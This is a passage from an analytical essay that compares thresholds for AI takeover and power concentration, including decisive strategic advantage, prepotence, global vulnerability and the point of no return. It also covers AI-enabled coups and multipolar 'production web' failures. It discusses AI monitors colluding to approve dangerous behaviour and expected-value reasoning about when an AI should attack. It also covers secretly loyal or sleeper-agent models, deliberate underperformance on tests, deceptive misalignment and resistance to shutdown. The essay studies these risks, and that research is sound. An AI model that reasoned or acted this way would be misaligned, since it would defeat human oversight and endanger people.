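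This defence has a serious weakness, because people would be relying on some AI systems to protect them from others. Carlsmith therefore uses a broader term, global vulnerability, for conditions in which humanity stays in power only because AIs do not choose to seek power or because active efforts to restrict their options succeed. The vulnerability is global if a failure has more than a trivial probability of leading to a full loss of control. A system that could trick its developers into leaving its values unchanged during training, but could not escape or take over, would be an example of a merely local vulnerability.

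Humanity can be vulnerable in this sense while every restriction is working. A company may be confident that its security would stop a system from escaping, but if the system could take over the world whenever that security failed, the whole world is already vulnerable. The company is in a worse position if it knows that the system could hack its way out and is counting on it not to try. People might also remove the restrictions themselves. Sotala lists several possible reasons: commercial pressure, crime or terrorism, a belief that confining the system is wrong, confidence that it is safe, and desperation, for instance when someone is close to death. Even a system that is still formally confined can effectively run a company if its advice has never been wrong and no employee will risk their job by ignoring it.

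None of this means that AI systems would attack by default. Carlsmith compares their developers to scientists doing an experiment beside a supervolcano. The scientists need the volcano not to erupt, but it might not have erupted whatever precautions they took. Similarly, an AI system might have a 1 per cent chance of taking over the world by lying, stealing and killing, but have no interest in trying.

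Carlsmith classifies vulnerabilities much as he classified DSAs, by how many AI systems would have to seek power and whether they would work together. He treats each copy of a model as a separate system, but would still call power-seeking unilateral if one copy escaped, multiplied and took over with its descendants.

In coordinated power-seeking, several AI systems help one another. For example, a system assigned to monitor another might approve behaviour that it recognises as dangerous. For this to end in a takeover, several systems must have goals that conflict with people's, be able to coordinate, and prefer this alliance to any other, including one that leaves some humans with a real share of power. Each system would also gain less from a takeover because it would have to share control of the world. Copies of one model are more likely than unrelated systems to share goals, but even they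 could be rivals if each wanted power for itself.

AI systems can also seek power without coordinating. Suppose one company's best model escapes, and people turn to another company's model for help. If the second model stops obeying them for reasons of its own, they have lost control of both. Anyone who predicts a takeover of this kind has to explain why the failures would come too close together for people to correct one before the next. Carlsmith suggests that a war or a natural disaster might improve many systems' chances of gaining power at once. One system's open rebellion might do the same. Others might join in the hope of sharing the gains, or act because they expected people to tighten control over all AI systems after defeating the first.

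Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent any single AI system from having a DSA. He is much less hopeful about avoiding the other kinds of vulnerability, since the protection against one system would come largely from other powerful systems. Some of that protection could instead come from AI tools that do not plan, or that pursue only their immediate task, because finding hidden flaws in code does not require long-term goals. Humans could contribute too, and in some fields defence may be so much easier than attack that weaker systems can hold back stronger ones. He still expects that, by default, developing superintelligent AI agents will lead to some kind of global vulnerability.

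### What the two thresholds capture

All the situations in the table are cases of global vulnerability, but not all involve a DSA or prepotence. The AI systems act for themselves, and a successful takeover would transform the Earth on the scale that Critch and Krueger require for prepotence.

| Situation | Does an actor have a DSA? | Is the AI system prepotent? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system would defeat everyone else, even if they united | Yes | Yes |
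| One AI system would defeat a divided humanity but not a united one | Yes, on the realistic reading | No |
| Several AI systems would win by coordinating, even against a united humanity | Yes, if the group counts as one actor | Yes, taken together |
| Several AI systems would escape control separately, and a united humanity could not stop them | No | Yes, taken together |
| One AI system would win only if people's restrictions on it failed | Not while they hold | Not if people deploy it with restrictions that hold |
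| One AI system has a 10 per cent chance of winning | No | No |

The two thresholds treat division among humans and division among AI systems differently. The unanimity condition in the definition of prepotence leaves out distrust between governments. An AI system deciding whether to attack would face governments that do distrust each other, so prepotence is a poor guide to when it would attack.

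If the AI systems are divided, prepotence is the more useful concept, because it can apply to them as a group. Several systems that each ignore human instructions for their own reasons may leave people powerless even if none of them dominates the world.

In the last two situations, neither threshold gives warning, although one security failure or one lucky attempt could end human control. A forecaster who watched only for a DSA or for prepotence would conclude that the danger was still in the future. That would be reasonable if AI systems could be relied on to wait until they were sure of winning.

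### Why an AI system might not wait

Sotala argues that rivals can give an AI system a reason to act before it has a DSA, even if it expects to have one eventually. If two systems could each get a DSA by preparing for long enough, each risks the other acting first while it waits. Each should then act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

For example, suppose an AI system would have a 10 per cent chance of success if it acted now. Waiting a year would increase this to 60 per cent, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that no rival will act in the meantime. If a rival does act, the system loses its opportunity, because either the rival wins or people respond by tightening their control over every AI system. Its overall chance if it waits is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent, so it does better to act now. Waiting would be better only if the chance that no rival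 would act were above about 17 per cent.

The rival may be reasoning in the same way. If each system expects the other to act soon, each has more reason to act soon itself, so both can end up doing so even though they would have preferred more time. Neither system has a DSA or is prepotent when it attacks, so each will probably lose.

Sotala compares acting now with acting later, but a system might also decide never to act. Carlsmith's framework includes that option, which makes a large difference. For the system with a strong motive and much to lose, success was worth 90 after subtracting its dislike of the path, failure −100, and continuing to obey 50. With a 10 per cent chance of success, acting now is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × (−100), or −81, so the system would be much better off obeying. Without rivals, only a system with little to lose would be tempted to act on a 10 per cent chance.

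But rivals can also make obedience less attractive. Suppose that when a rival acts, the system ends up as badly off as if its own attempt had failed. Obeying forever is then worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−100), or −85, which is slightly worse than acting now. Waiting a year and then trying is worth about −89. The system attacks because it expects to lose almost everything anyway. However, the result is very sensitive to the chance it assigns to no rival acting. If that chance rose from 10 to 13 per cent, obeying forever would be the best choice. Early attacks are therefore most likely among systems that are sure their rivals are about to act and expect no good outcome from obeying.

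An attack that fails may still be a catastrophe, and Sotala's term major strategic advantage (MSA) covers this case. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. An AI system with a 10 per cent chance of taking over might have a much higher chance of killing that many people in the attempt.

An MSA may require only one or two of what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or the manipulation of people. Sotala writes in the published chapter that these capabilities could emerge anywhere between today's specialised systems and full superintelligence. How good a system has to be at designing pathogens depends on how well the world can detect and treat them, so an MSA, like prepotence, depends partly on the defenders. An MSA need not involve superhuman ability, since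 a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build systems that are not yet enormously capable. Many of these systems attack despite poor odds, because each suspects that another is stronger, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. More attempts also make it more likely that one will succeed. If five systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of taking over, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 41 per cent. The attempts would not really be independent, because a failed one might frighten governments into shutting down the other systems. Carlsmith notes that people can learn from a failure as long as they remain in control afterwards. Sotala worries that a failed attack might instead weaken institutions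 and make cooperation harder, leaving the world less able to deal with the next one.

### The point of no return

Even an early attack may come after the last opportunity to prevent it. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that people who want to reduce the risk should care most about the "point of no return", when they lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He was writing partly for people planning their careers. Someone who spends six years getting a qualification to work on AI safety needs to know whether the work could still make a difference by then, and that chance may end long before AI systems seize power. He compares his argument to a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord that in cases such as climate change, where the effects come long after their causes, we should focus on the time when people can still do something.

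Kokotajlo gives three examples of how people could lose the chance to prevent an AI takeover before it happens. In the first, a superhuman AI agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and other developers are about to build and release their own. Those systems may take years to conquer the world, but by then people can stop them only with another unsafe system. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents any attempt to slow their development. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion makes public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI companies can take the risk seriously.

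The examples show why he came to prefer the concept to a DSA. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he withdrew his argument about technological leads, he also said he was thinking less about DSAs and more about points of no return. A DSA does not settle the outcome, because its holder may never use it, or may try and fail through bad luck. The outcome may also be settled when nobody has a DSA. In the example of AI spreading through the economy, no actor dominates the world, and the technology is not prepotent, because people lose their chance to stop it only because they disagree.

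Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before AI noticeably speeds up world economic growth. That point might be the day a dangerous system finishes training, or a period years earlier. When Kokotajlo later reviewed the essay, he still held this view and added that he thought most of the risk came from such scenarios.

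A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's original essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what people can do, and gave the example of a falling ball. To put numbers on it, a ball falling from rest gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, ignoring air resistance. If the only net available can stop it at up to 49 metres per second, the point of no return comes after five seconds. If the net can stop it at twice that speed, the point comes after ten. So we can't work out when the point of no return comes before deciding how strong a net to buy. Similarly, a treaty that governments could enforce within a month would delay the point of no return for AI.

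The reader also doubted that there would be a single date, arguing that people lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener did not abandon his other work to study how to control intelligent machines. Kokotajlo agreed that the concept is relative, and had said in the essay that influence might disappear gradually. He replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return cannot already be in the past.

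That reply creates its own difficulty. Suppose people's influence over AI halves every year, and the point of no return comes when they have a tenth of what they have today. It is then always a little over three years away, whether someone asks in 2026 or in 2036, although people would have about a thousandth as much influence by 2036. To use the concept as a warning, people would have to measure from a fixed starting level. It also isn't certain that influence only declines. Another commenter pointed out that people trying to prevent a takeover today are working on systems they can't yet see, and will understand the task better as it gets closer.

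### An earlier warning line

The best reason to keep the DSA as the threshold for AI takeover is its connection with motive. A system that wants power has a reason to behave well until it reaches that threshold, because a takeover attempt before then would probably fail. Years of good behaviour by weaker systems may therefore be little evidence of what a stronger one will do. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's argument, says the usual worry is about the first AI system that is both motivated to attempt a takeover and likely to succeed. The point of no return has no such connection with what any AI system wants. It also depends on which people are asking and what they can do, whereas a DSA at least compares one actor's strength with everyone else's.

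But even a clearly defined threshold can be hard to recognise. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* predicts that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became a decisive capability. The essay is about rivalry between states, but developers would have the same trouble with their own systems, especially if a power-seeking system had reason to hide its strength. Watching for the threshold also wouldn't help against a system that attacked before reaching it.

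Carlsmith has moved towards a threshold that comes earlier. People often say that developers must get AI safety right on the "first critical try", meaning that they could not learn from a failure. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, he tied the first such try to the moment when AIs get a DSA over humanity. In the later essay, he ties it to global vulnerability, which begins once a failure has a non-trivial chance of being irrecoverable.

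Global vulnerability seems the better warning threshold, because people can test for it before any AI system is likely to succeed at a takeover. A developer can ask what a system could do if monitoring failed or a password leaked, and can partly test this by relaxing restrictions in a closed environment. If the system could escape and acquire resources faster than anyone could respond, the developer is already depending on its own security or on the system's restraint. The developer can learn this without first deciding whether the system would defeat every army in the world.

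This threshold also has problems. Carlsmith doesn't say how large a "non-trivial" probability is, and a cautious government might choose 0.1 per cent and a company 10 per cent. The condition could also last for as long as powerful AI systems exist, so people can't use the threshold alone to decide when it would be safe to continue. Sotala's figure of ten million deaths is more definite, but an MSA measures the damage an AI system could do rather than its chance of taking power. A system that was good only at designing pathogens might exceed that figure with no chance of taking power. A system that gradually took over the management of companies and ministries might kill no one.

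## Which threshold matters when people use AI to seize power?

An AI system that doesn't seek power can still help its owners take it. Power concentration, in which a small group of people gains control over everyone else, works best if the AI systems do exactly what the group orders. Prepotence is a poor threshold for this danger because a system is prepotent only if no group of humans, including those who control it, could stop the transformation it causes. If a dictator can switch off the AI systems that keep him in power, they are not prepotent, even if he has complete control over everyone else.

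### The dictator's off switch

Under Critch and Krueger's definition, a system is not prepotent if any collective of humans, however small, could stop it. A dictator alone might not count as a collective, but a dictator and his chief engineer would. If those two can switch the system off, it is not prepotent, even if they would never want to, because the unanimity condition assumes that they do.

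An off switch keeps the dictator's AI systems from being prepotent only if it can stop the transformation as well as the machines. If the systems had already released an organism that was transforming the oceans, switching them off would be too late, and they could be prepotent even though they had obeyed every order.

On an alternative reading, a system is prepotent if everyone except the rulers could not stop it, even if they all agreed to try. This is closer to what the subjects of an automated dictatorship would mean by losing control, and the text gives it a little support. Critch and Krueger define prepotence "relative to humanity", which suggests that a system could also be prepotent relative to a smaller group. They also write that people may need to keep "safe and legitimate" means of shutting powerful systems down, and an off switch controlled by a usurper would not be legitimate.

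Other passages also count against the alternative reading. Critch and Krueger's ordinary case of control is an owner shutting down his own machine. They treat a sufficiently united institution as a single human stakeholder, and a junta could qualify. The best evidence is their example of malicious deployment, in which a military or terrorist organisation builds a misaligned prepotent system in the "misguided hope of controlling it" to threaten its enemies. Presumably the hope is misguided because a system the organisation could control would not be prepotent.

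Prepotence requires that no coalition of humans can guarantee an end to the transformation. The alternative reading requires this only for coalitions that contain none of the rulers. Every prepotent system therefore meets the alternative requirement, but many systems that meet it are not prepotent.

The alternative reading also requires someone to decide who the rulers are. Suppose a council of nine controls the AI systems, and any five members can shut them down. If the rulers are the three most powerful members, the other six could still stop the systems, so the systems are not prepotent on either reading. If the rulers are a bloc of five, the remaining four could not stop the systems, so the same systems are prepotent on the alternative reading. An analyst could therefore call almost any sufficiently powerful technology prepotent by not counting the people who control it among those who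 could stop it.

The alternative reading would also largely duplicate the idea of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A group whose AI systems can withstand everyone else combined is already close to having a DSA on the strict reading. It seems better to keep the original definition and say that such systems are unstoppable for the people living under them.

### Ruling without other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how even dictators have until now depended on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. All of these people can refuse. In established democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which makes it hard for a plotter to recruit them.

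Refusal is a strong protection partly because a coup needs so many people to obey. Suppose twenty officers must carry out an order, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty obey is about 12 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all make the same decision, so if the model has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that every copy obeys is close to 90 per cent. For the same reason, developers who trained the model to refuse such orders reliably could stop every copy at once.

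Forethought assumes AI systems that can operate robots and surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Like Karnofsky, it expects companies to be able to run a vast number of copies. If the systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, one company's copies could do as much work by 2030 as 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people worldwide now work full time in research and development. Even 5 million might be more than the number who now work on weapons research, but such a wide range gives little indication of how far one company could outdo the rest of the world.

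Soldiers and manual workers would be harder to replace than researchers. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, but it accepts that robots would first have to improve a great deal. A ruler could do without many officials sooner, because AI systems could conduct surveillance, censor and harass opponents without relying on people who might resign or talk to a journalist.

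Automation would also weaken people who never worked for the state. In *Extreme power concentration*, first published in 2025 by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if machines did all the economic and military work. Governments would also benefit less from looking after their people. At present, healthy and contented citizens work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of its revenue, a government that cared only about money would cater to them instead.

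### How a few people could get control of the machines

Forethought's analysis rests on three risk factors, which it calls singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

An AI system with a singular loyalty openly obeys one person or a small group. People can build one even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power seems threatening. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle what they should do if the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

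A secretly loyal system appears to work for its official users while serving somebody else. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do its research to build this loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors until some of them controlled military equipment. Researchers have already shown that a developer can plant hidden behaviour in a model by creating "sleeper agents", which hide their aims until they get a chance to act. It would be much harder to preserve such behaviour through several generations of models and then get them past a suspicious army's inspectors.

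Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful systems. Forethought reports that the cost of developing a leading model has been rising 2.5-fold a year, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. Organisations willing to stay behind the leader face less of a barrier, because the computing power needed for any given level of performance has been falling threefold a year. A model that cost $900 million in computation to train would cost about $100 million two years later. But two years might be too long to wait if AI systems were improving themselves. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone will produce as much progress as three recent years.

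Access could also narrow inside the leading company. Researchers today need powerful models to do their jobs, but a company that had automated its research could restrict those models to a few executives. The executives could then tell the models to do badly on tests, so that outsiders would underestimate the models' abilities.

Each risk factor can lead to the others. In Forethought's longest scenario, Nathan Reeves, the head of a centralised US project, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Because he fears the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he orders these systems to make every later system secretly loyal to him. The army then buys drones and tanks that run on these later systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

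Plotters might also hack an army's robots or secretly build their own. Both require great technical superiority, but hacking could be easier if many of the robots ran similar software.

### Why a coup needs much less than a decisive strategic advantage

Reeves has a powerful army, but he would not have needed one that could beat every other army in the world, because foreign armies may not be involved at all. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A general who commands a tenth of an army can take the capital if the rest stay in their barracks, even though he would lose if they fought.

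A DSA is therefore far too high a threshold for protecting a country from a coup. A government that watched only for signs that somebody could dominate the world might lose power to a group that controlled little more than the capital. Forethought proposes the more useful limit that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The number needed depends on the country and on how the rest of its forces would behave.

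Power might also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a United States in which elections still take place and the candidate who offers people the nicest material benefits wins. In this scenario, voters are getting richer and have little to complain about, but a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, writes that the most important political question might then be whether elections matter at all.

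Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours tells a similar story about a fictional company, Apex AI. The US government places all AI development under a council of nine. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict collapse, and he drops the idea. Apex's executives eventually become strong enough to seize the council openly, but they don't need to. The public wouldn't learn from any single event in the story that Apex had taken control of the country.

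### From one country to the world

Forethought argues that a coup in the leading country could still lead to domination of the world, because very rapid AI progress might make that country far stronger than all the others. The plotters could take over a state that already had a DSA, or was about to get one, rather than build one from nothing.

80,000 Hours is more cautious about this step. No existing institution, including the most powerful government, is close to making all the important decisions about the future. No country has more than a quarter of the world's income. In the story about Apex, the US economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. If the United States had started with a quarter of world output, it would then have half.

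A country might also come to dominate the world economy simply by growing faster than everyone else, which 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world". Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It would reach 99 per cent of world output in about 24 years, or in less than nine if its output doubled every year. But it would have to keep its technology to itself all that time, and even an enormous economic lead might not protect it from nuclear retaliation.

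The DSA threshold is therefore useful for judging how far a coup's effects could spread. If the country has a DSA, no outside power can restrain the new rulers or shelter their opponents. Otherwise, the new rulers pose the same kind of danger as past dictators, although AI may make them harder to remove.

### Would power stay distributed?

Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis gives a reason to doubt that a few people could keep the best AI systems to themselves. They argue that once someone can direct a powerful system effectively, other people will want a share of the control, rivals will try to copy it, and its makers will be able to profit by selling copies. Forethought replies that companies are least likely to sell the abilities that matter most in a coup, such as hacking and weapons design, because these are too dangerous to release. The two views are compatible, because competition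 might take as long as a year to spread an ability, while a coup might take only a week.

Power could also stay distributed if AI systems turned out less capable than many people expect or could not speed up their own development by much. 80,000 Hours adds that most people who are powerful today would lose from a coup and have the means to resist one. Plotters might also hold back for fear that their AI systems could turn on them.

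People might welcome some concentration of power because it would reduce other dangers. A developer with no competitors would not have to neglect safety to keep up, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours acknowledges these benefits but argues that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless in the meantime. It also warns that some safeguards against one group help another. Giving officials more authority over AI companies, for example, would make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

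The same difficulty affects off switches. Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off switch that works without relying on the AI system's judgement. This would make it harder for the weapons to escape all human control, but it wouldn't prevent a dictatorship if the dictator held the switch. Sharing the switch creates other problems. If any one of ten officials could shut down the army, a plotter would need to bribe only one of them to disarm the defenders. If all ten had to agree to shut it down, a plotter who already commanded the army would need only one ally among them to keep it running.

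Forethought also wants AI systems to refuse to take part in coups. Developers would have to train a robot soldier, for example, to refuse an order to fire on parliament but never to resist being switched off, because a robot soldier that resists shutdown threatens everyone. They would also have to train systems to recognise a coup when the person ordering it claims to be acting legally. Developers could have a committee interpret the rules, but Forethought points out that if the systems always deferred to the committee, its members could stage the coup themselves.

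### How human rule could become prepotent

AI systems that enforce a dictator's rule may become prepotent later. The table follows a regime that is already too strong for any foreign power to defeat. Its AI systems are transforming the Earth on the scale that Critch and Krueger require for prepotence.

| Stage | Who could stop the AI systems | Are the systems prepotent? |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler relies on human soldiers, officials and workers | The ruler, or his staff if enough of them refuse to work | No |
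| AI systems do this work, and the ruler keeps an off switch | The ruler | No |
| The ruler destroys the switch, or dies without passing it on | Nobody | Yes |
| The AI systems stop obeying and disable the switch | Nobody | Yes |

A ruler has good reason to reach the second stage, because human allies can betray him. Forethought expects that he could eventually replace even the people who helped him seize power. A regime in one country would be less secure than the one in the table, because people in other countries might still be able to stop it. Prepotence is defined relative to all of humanity, so if foreign armies could destroy the regime's data centres, its AI systems would not be prepotent, even after the ruler had lost control of them.

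It is less obvious why he would give up the switch. One reason is that the switch is his regime's weakest point, since anyone who stole it or forced him to use it could bring the regime down. He might also want his laws to outlive him. 80,000 Hours observes that human dictators die, but a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values permanently. He could tell the systems to follow his present instructions forever and ignore later orders, including his own.

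If the AI systems obeyed, nobody could stop them from then on, and they would have become prepotent by following instructions. This would not be an AI takeover, because the systems would not have seized power for themselves.

The ruler might try to avoid this by leaving the switch to an heir. The systems would then remain stoppable as long as each heir passed the switch on and the systems accepted the new owner. People could lose the ability to stop the systems if a single owner died unexpectedly, or if the founder had allowed his heirs to use the switch only for purposes he had approved.

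An AI system might also take control against the ruler's wishes. Forethought warns that coup plotters might unknowingly use deceptively misaligned systems, which hide that their goals differ from what people intended. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power for themselves. Plotters who use AI make an AI takeover easier because they have to give the systems weapons and authority, and exclude most of the people who could have helped supervise the systems.

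If an AI system conquers a country and then hands it to its user, that is some evidence of loyalty but not proof, because a disloyal system might do the same if it still needed the ruler's signature to get control of more factories. The best time to test the system's loyalty would be before the coup, when other people could still act on the results.

### When does the rule become irreversible?

For the rulers' subjects, the decisive change comes when AI systems can police the country and run its economy without them. Until then, they can desert, strike or revolt, though they may fail. Afterwards, they have to wait for something they don't control, such as a quarrel among the rulers, a disputed succession, a foreign invasion or a change of heart.

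AI could remove several of these possibilities. A ruler with no human allies can't quarrel with them, and a government that preserves his values after his death needs no succession. 80,000 Hours notes that a regime that rules the whole world has no external threats. Suppose a quarrel, a succession crisis and an invasion each had an independent 1 per cent chance of ending the regime in any year. The regime would last about 34 years on average. If only one of these dangers remained, the average would rise to 100 years, and if none did, the regime might never end.

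Prepotence identifies the point at which nobody can switch the AI off, which is the decisive change for humanity as a whole, including the ruler. That point may come long after the ruler's subjects have lost all influence, and it might never come if each ruler guards the off switch carefully.

Prepotence is therefore a poor measure of political freedom. The unanimity condition assumes that the ruler agrees to stop, but his subjects may have no way to make him. A prisoner in one of his camps gains nothing from the ruler's power to release everyone. But a ruler can change his mind, and one of his heirs might be kinder or more easily persuaded, whereas an AI system that nobody can switch off offers no such chance.

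### Is permanent human rule as bad as extinction?

Critch and Krueger chose to write about extinction because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it is important to avoid. People who disagree about which governments are tyrannies can still agree that humanity should survive. Critch and Krueger deliberately left out futures in which humanity survives but does badly. They report that Bostrom had described two such outcomes as existential risks. In "permanent stagnation", civilisation never reaches technological maturity, and in "flawed realization", it reaches it in a way that is dismal and irreparable. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could be an example of either.

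Critch and Krueger say they left out such outcomes to avoid a debate about what makes a future bad enough to count, and because they thought most readers would not expect the word "existential" to cover them. They also say that leaving an issue out is not a judgement of its importance, so their choice doesn't support the claim that permanent tyranny would be less serious than extinction.

80,000 Hours argues that extreme power concentration is one of the world's most pressing problems. People willing to seize power may also be cruel or selfish, and those who start with good intentions have little reason to keep them once nobody can remove them from power. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A regime with similar intentions and an automated army might last far longer. Even a kind ruler could do lasting harm by making the moral errors of their time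 permanent, as the Romans or the Victorians would have done if they could have locked in their values.

There are also reasons to think such a future would be less bad than extinction. 80,000 Hours mentions three but doesn't find them particularly compelling. Advanced AI might create so much wealth that politically powerless people could live better than the richest people do today, if their rulers let them. Rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone, though 80,000 Hours adds that they could still be brutal out of spite or fanaticism. And some people might take power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race between AI developers, and then govern well.

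Extinction also rules out any recovery, while a human ruler who keeps the switch might one day use it. How much that possibility matters depends on how likely he is to use it and how much people suffer in the meantime. If the regime treats them decently, they are clearly better off than if humanity had died out. If it keeps billions in misery for thousands of years, a small chance of reform at the end may do little to make up for it, and some people would consider extinction the lesser evil.

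Critch and Krueger's test of alignment is human survival. By that test, a system that no one could switch off and that enforced a dead tyrant's laws on a healthy population forever would be prepotent but not misaligned. Anyone who regards that future as being as bad as extinction will need a safety test for prepotent AI that covers more than human survival.

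## Which threshold matters when no single actor dominates?

In a multipolar scenario, several actors hold comparable power and none can dominate the rest, so none has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A balance of power has often saved countries from conquest, but it protects only those with some power to affect it. The great powers of 1910 kept one another in check, yet most people in Africa lived under colonial rule. If the leading powers of the future were AI systems, or companies run by AI systems, all of humanity could be similarly unprotected.

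Prepotence is possible even when no single actor dominates. Competing AI systems are prepotent as a group if even a united humanity could not stop their combined effect on the Earth.

### Many systems, many owners

Under Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis, outsiders will seek a share of control over any powerful AI system and rivals will copy it, which is a reason to expect a multipolar world. The system's makers may also quarrel, because a team that never felt sure of success may not have discussed what to do with a working system. Its members may discover how much they disagree only when the stakes are high.

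When many groups build AI, the result may not be any single group's responsibility. In the example where one group's system becomes prepotent by learning from another group's open-source algorithm, some members of each group might have foreseen the result, but each group would still have had reasons to continue with its own product. Critch and Krueger think it relatively likely that humans would not survive, because nobody had tried to make the combination safe. A regulator who tested the two products separately would have found neither prepotent.

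They give an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether people could coordinate well enough to avoid such accidents, and do not choose between them. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, which banned CFCs only 14 years after scientists discovered in 1973 that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets.

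Critch and Krueger also imagine that half of humanity suddenly becomes able to think a thousand times faster. In one day, these people could do almost three years' worth of ordinary human thinking. None of them would dominate the others, but their industries might ruin the environment, or their struggles for power might turn violent, before anyone worked out how to restrain them.

### The production web

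*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing firms use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their job. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

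The most automated companies can negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Suppliers of materials, property, construction and power join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops an engineering assistant that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired all their human workers with generous packages and replaced them with software and robots.

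Each company is roughly maximising production in its industry. Its true objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that its makers tuned for productive business practices. People receive many very cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust cases depend on showing that consumers are worse off, and they aren't. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them.

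Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can stop the companies. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humans can no longer survive.

By the end of the story, the web is prepotent. Humans know "with collective certainty" that they are in danger and still cannot stop the web, which is close to the situation the unanimity condition describes. At the beginning, people could have deleted the software. In between, there may be a long period when they could still stop the web but don't.

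Critch shows how this might happen in another version, where some banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. If all of humanity agreed on a shutdown, it would have to fight only the companies. If humanity could win that fight, the web is not yet prepotent, although extinction may already be the most likely outcome.

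Suppose that countries with half of the world's output limit AI and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the other half grows by 15 per cent. After twenty years, the cautious countries produce about a tenth of world output. They might have been able to force a shutdown at the start, but by then they probably couldn't.

Critch calls competition of this kind a "robust agent-agnostic process". A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. The production web also ends the same way whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI system might achieve little, because others would take over its role. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving the systems strong preferences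 against human extinction.

The weakest part of the story is the AI managers' change from serving people to neglecting them. If each manager did what its shareholders wanted, it could compete hard and still set something aside to keep them alive. Suppose a company that reinvests everything grows by 30 per cent a year. A rival that diverts 1 per cent of this investment to human needs grows by 29.7 per cent, and after fifty years it is still 89 per cent as large. But if human needs take 20 per cent, the rival grows by 24 per cent and ends up only about 9 per cent as large. Competition is therefore most dangerous while looking after people takes a large share of output. It could also do harm if boards stopped checking what their AI managers do because every check slows the company down.

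### A whimper or a bang

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) considers two paths to failure more likely than the stereotype of a malicious AI system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. He thinks something like the stereotype could happen if progress were fast enough.

On the first path, society ends up pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade voters more easily than to help them work out which candidate would create the society they want, because anyone can check how a person votes. As AI takes over more decisions, the measures reflect what people care about less and less. Police forces improve the crime figures by suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. When investors want to change the world with their profits, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have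 succeeded.

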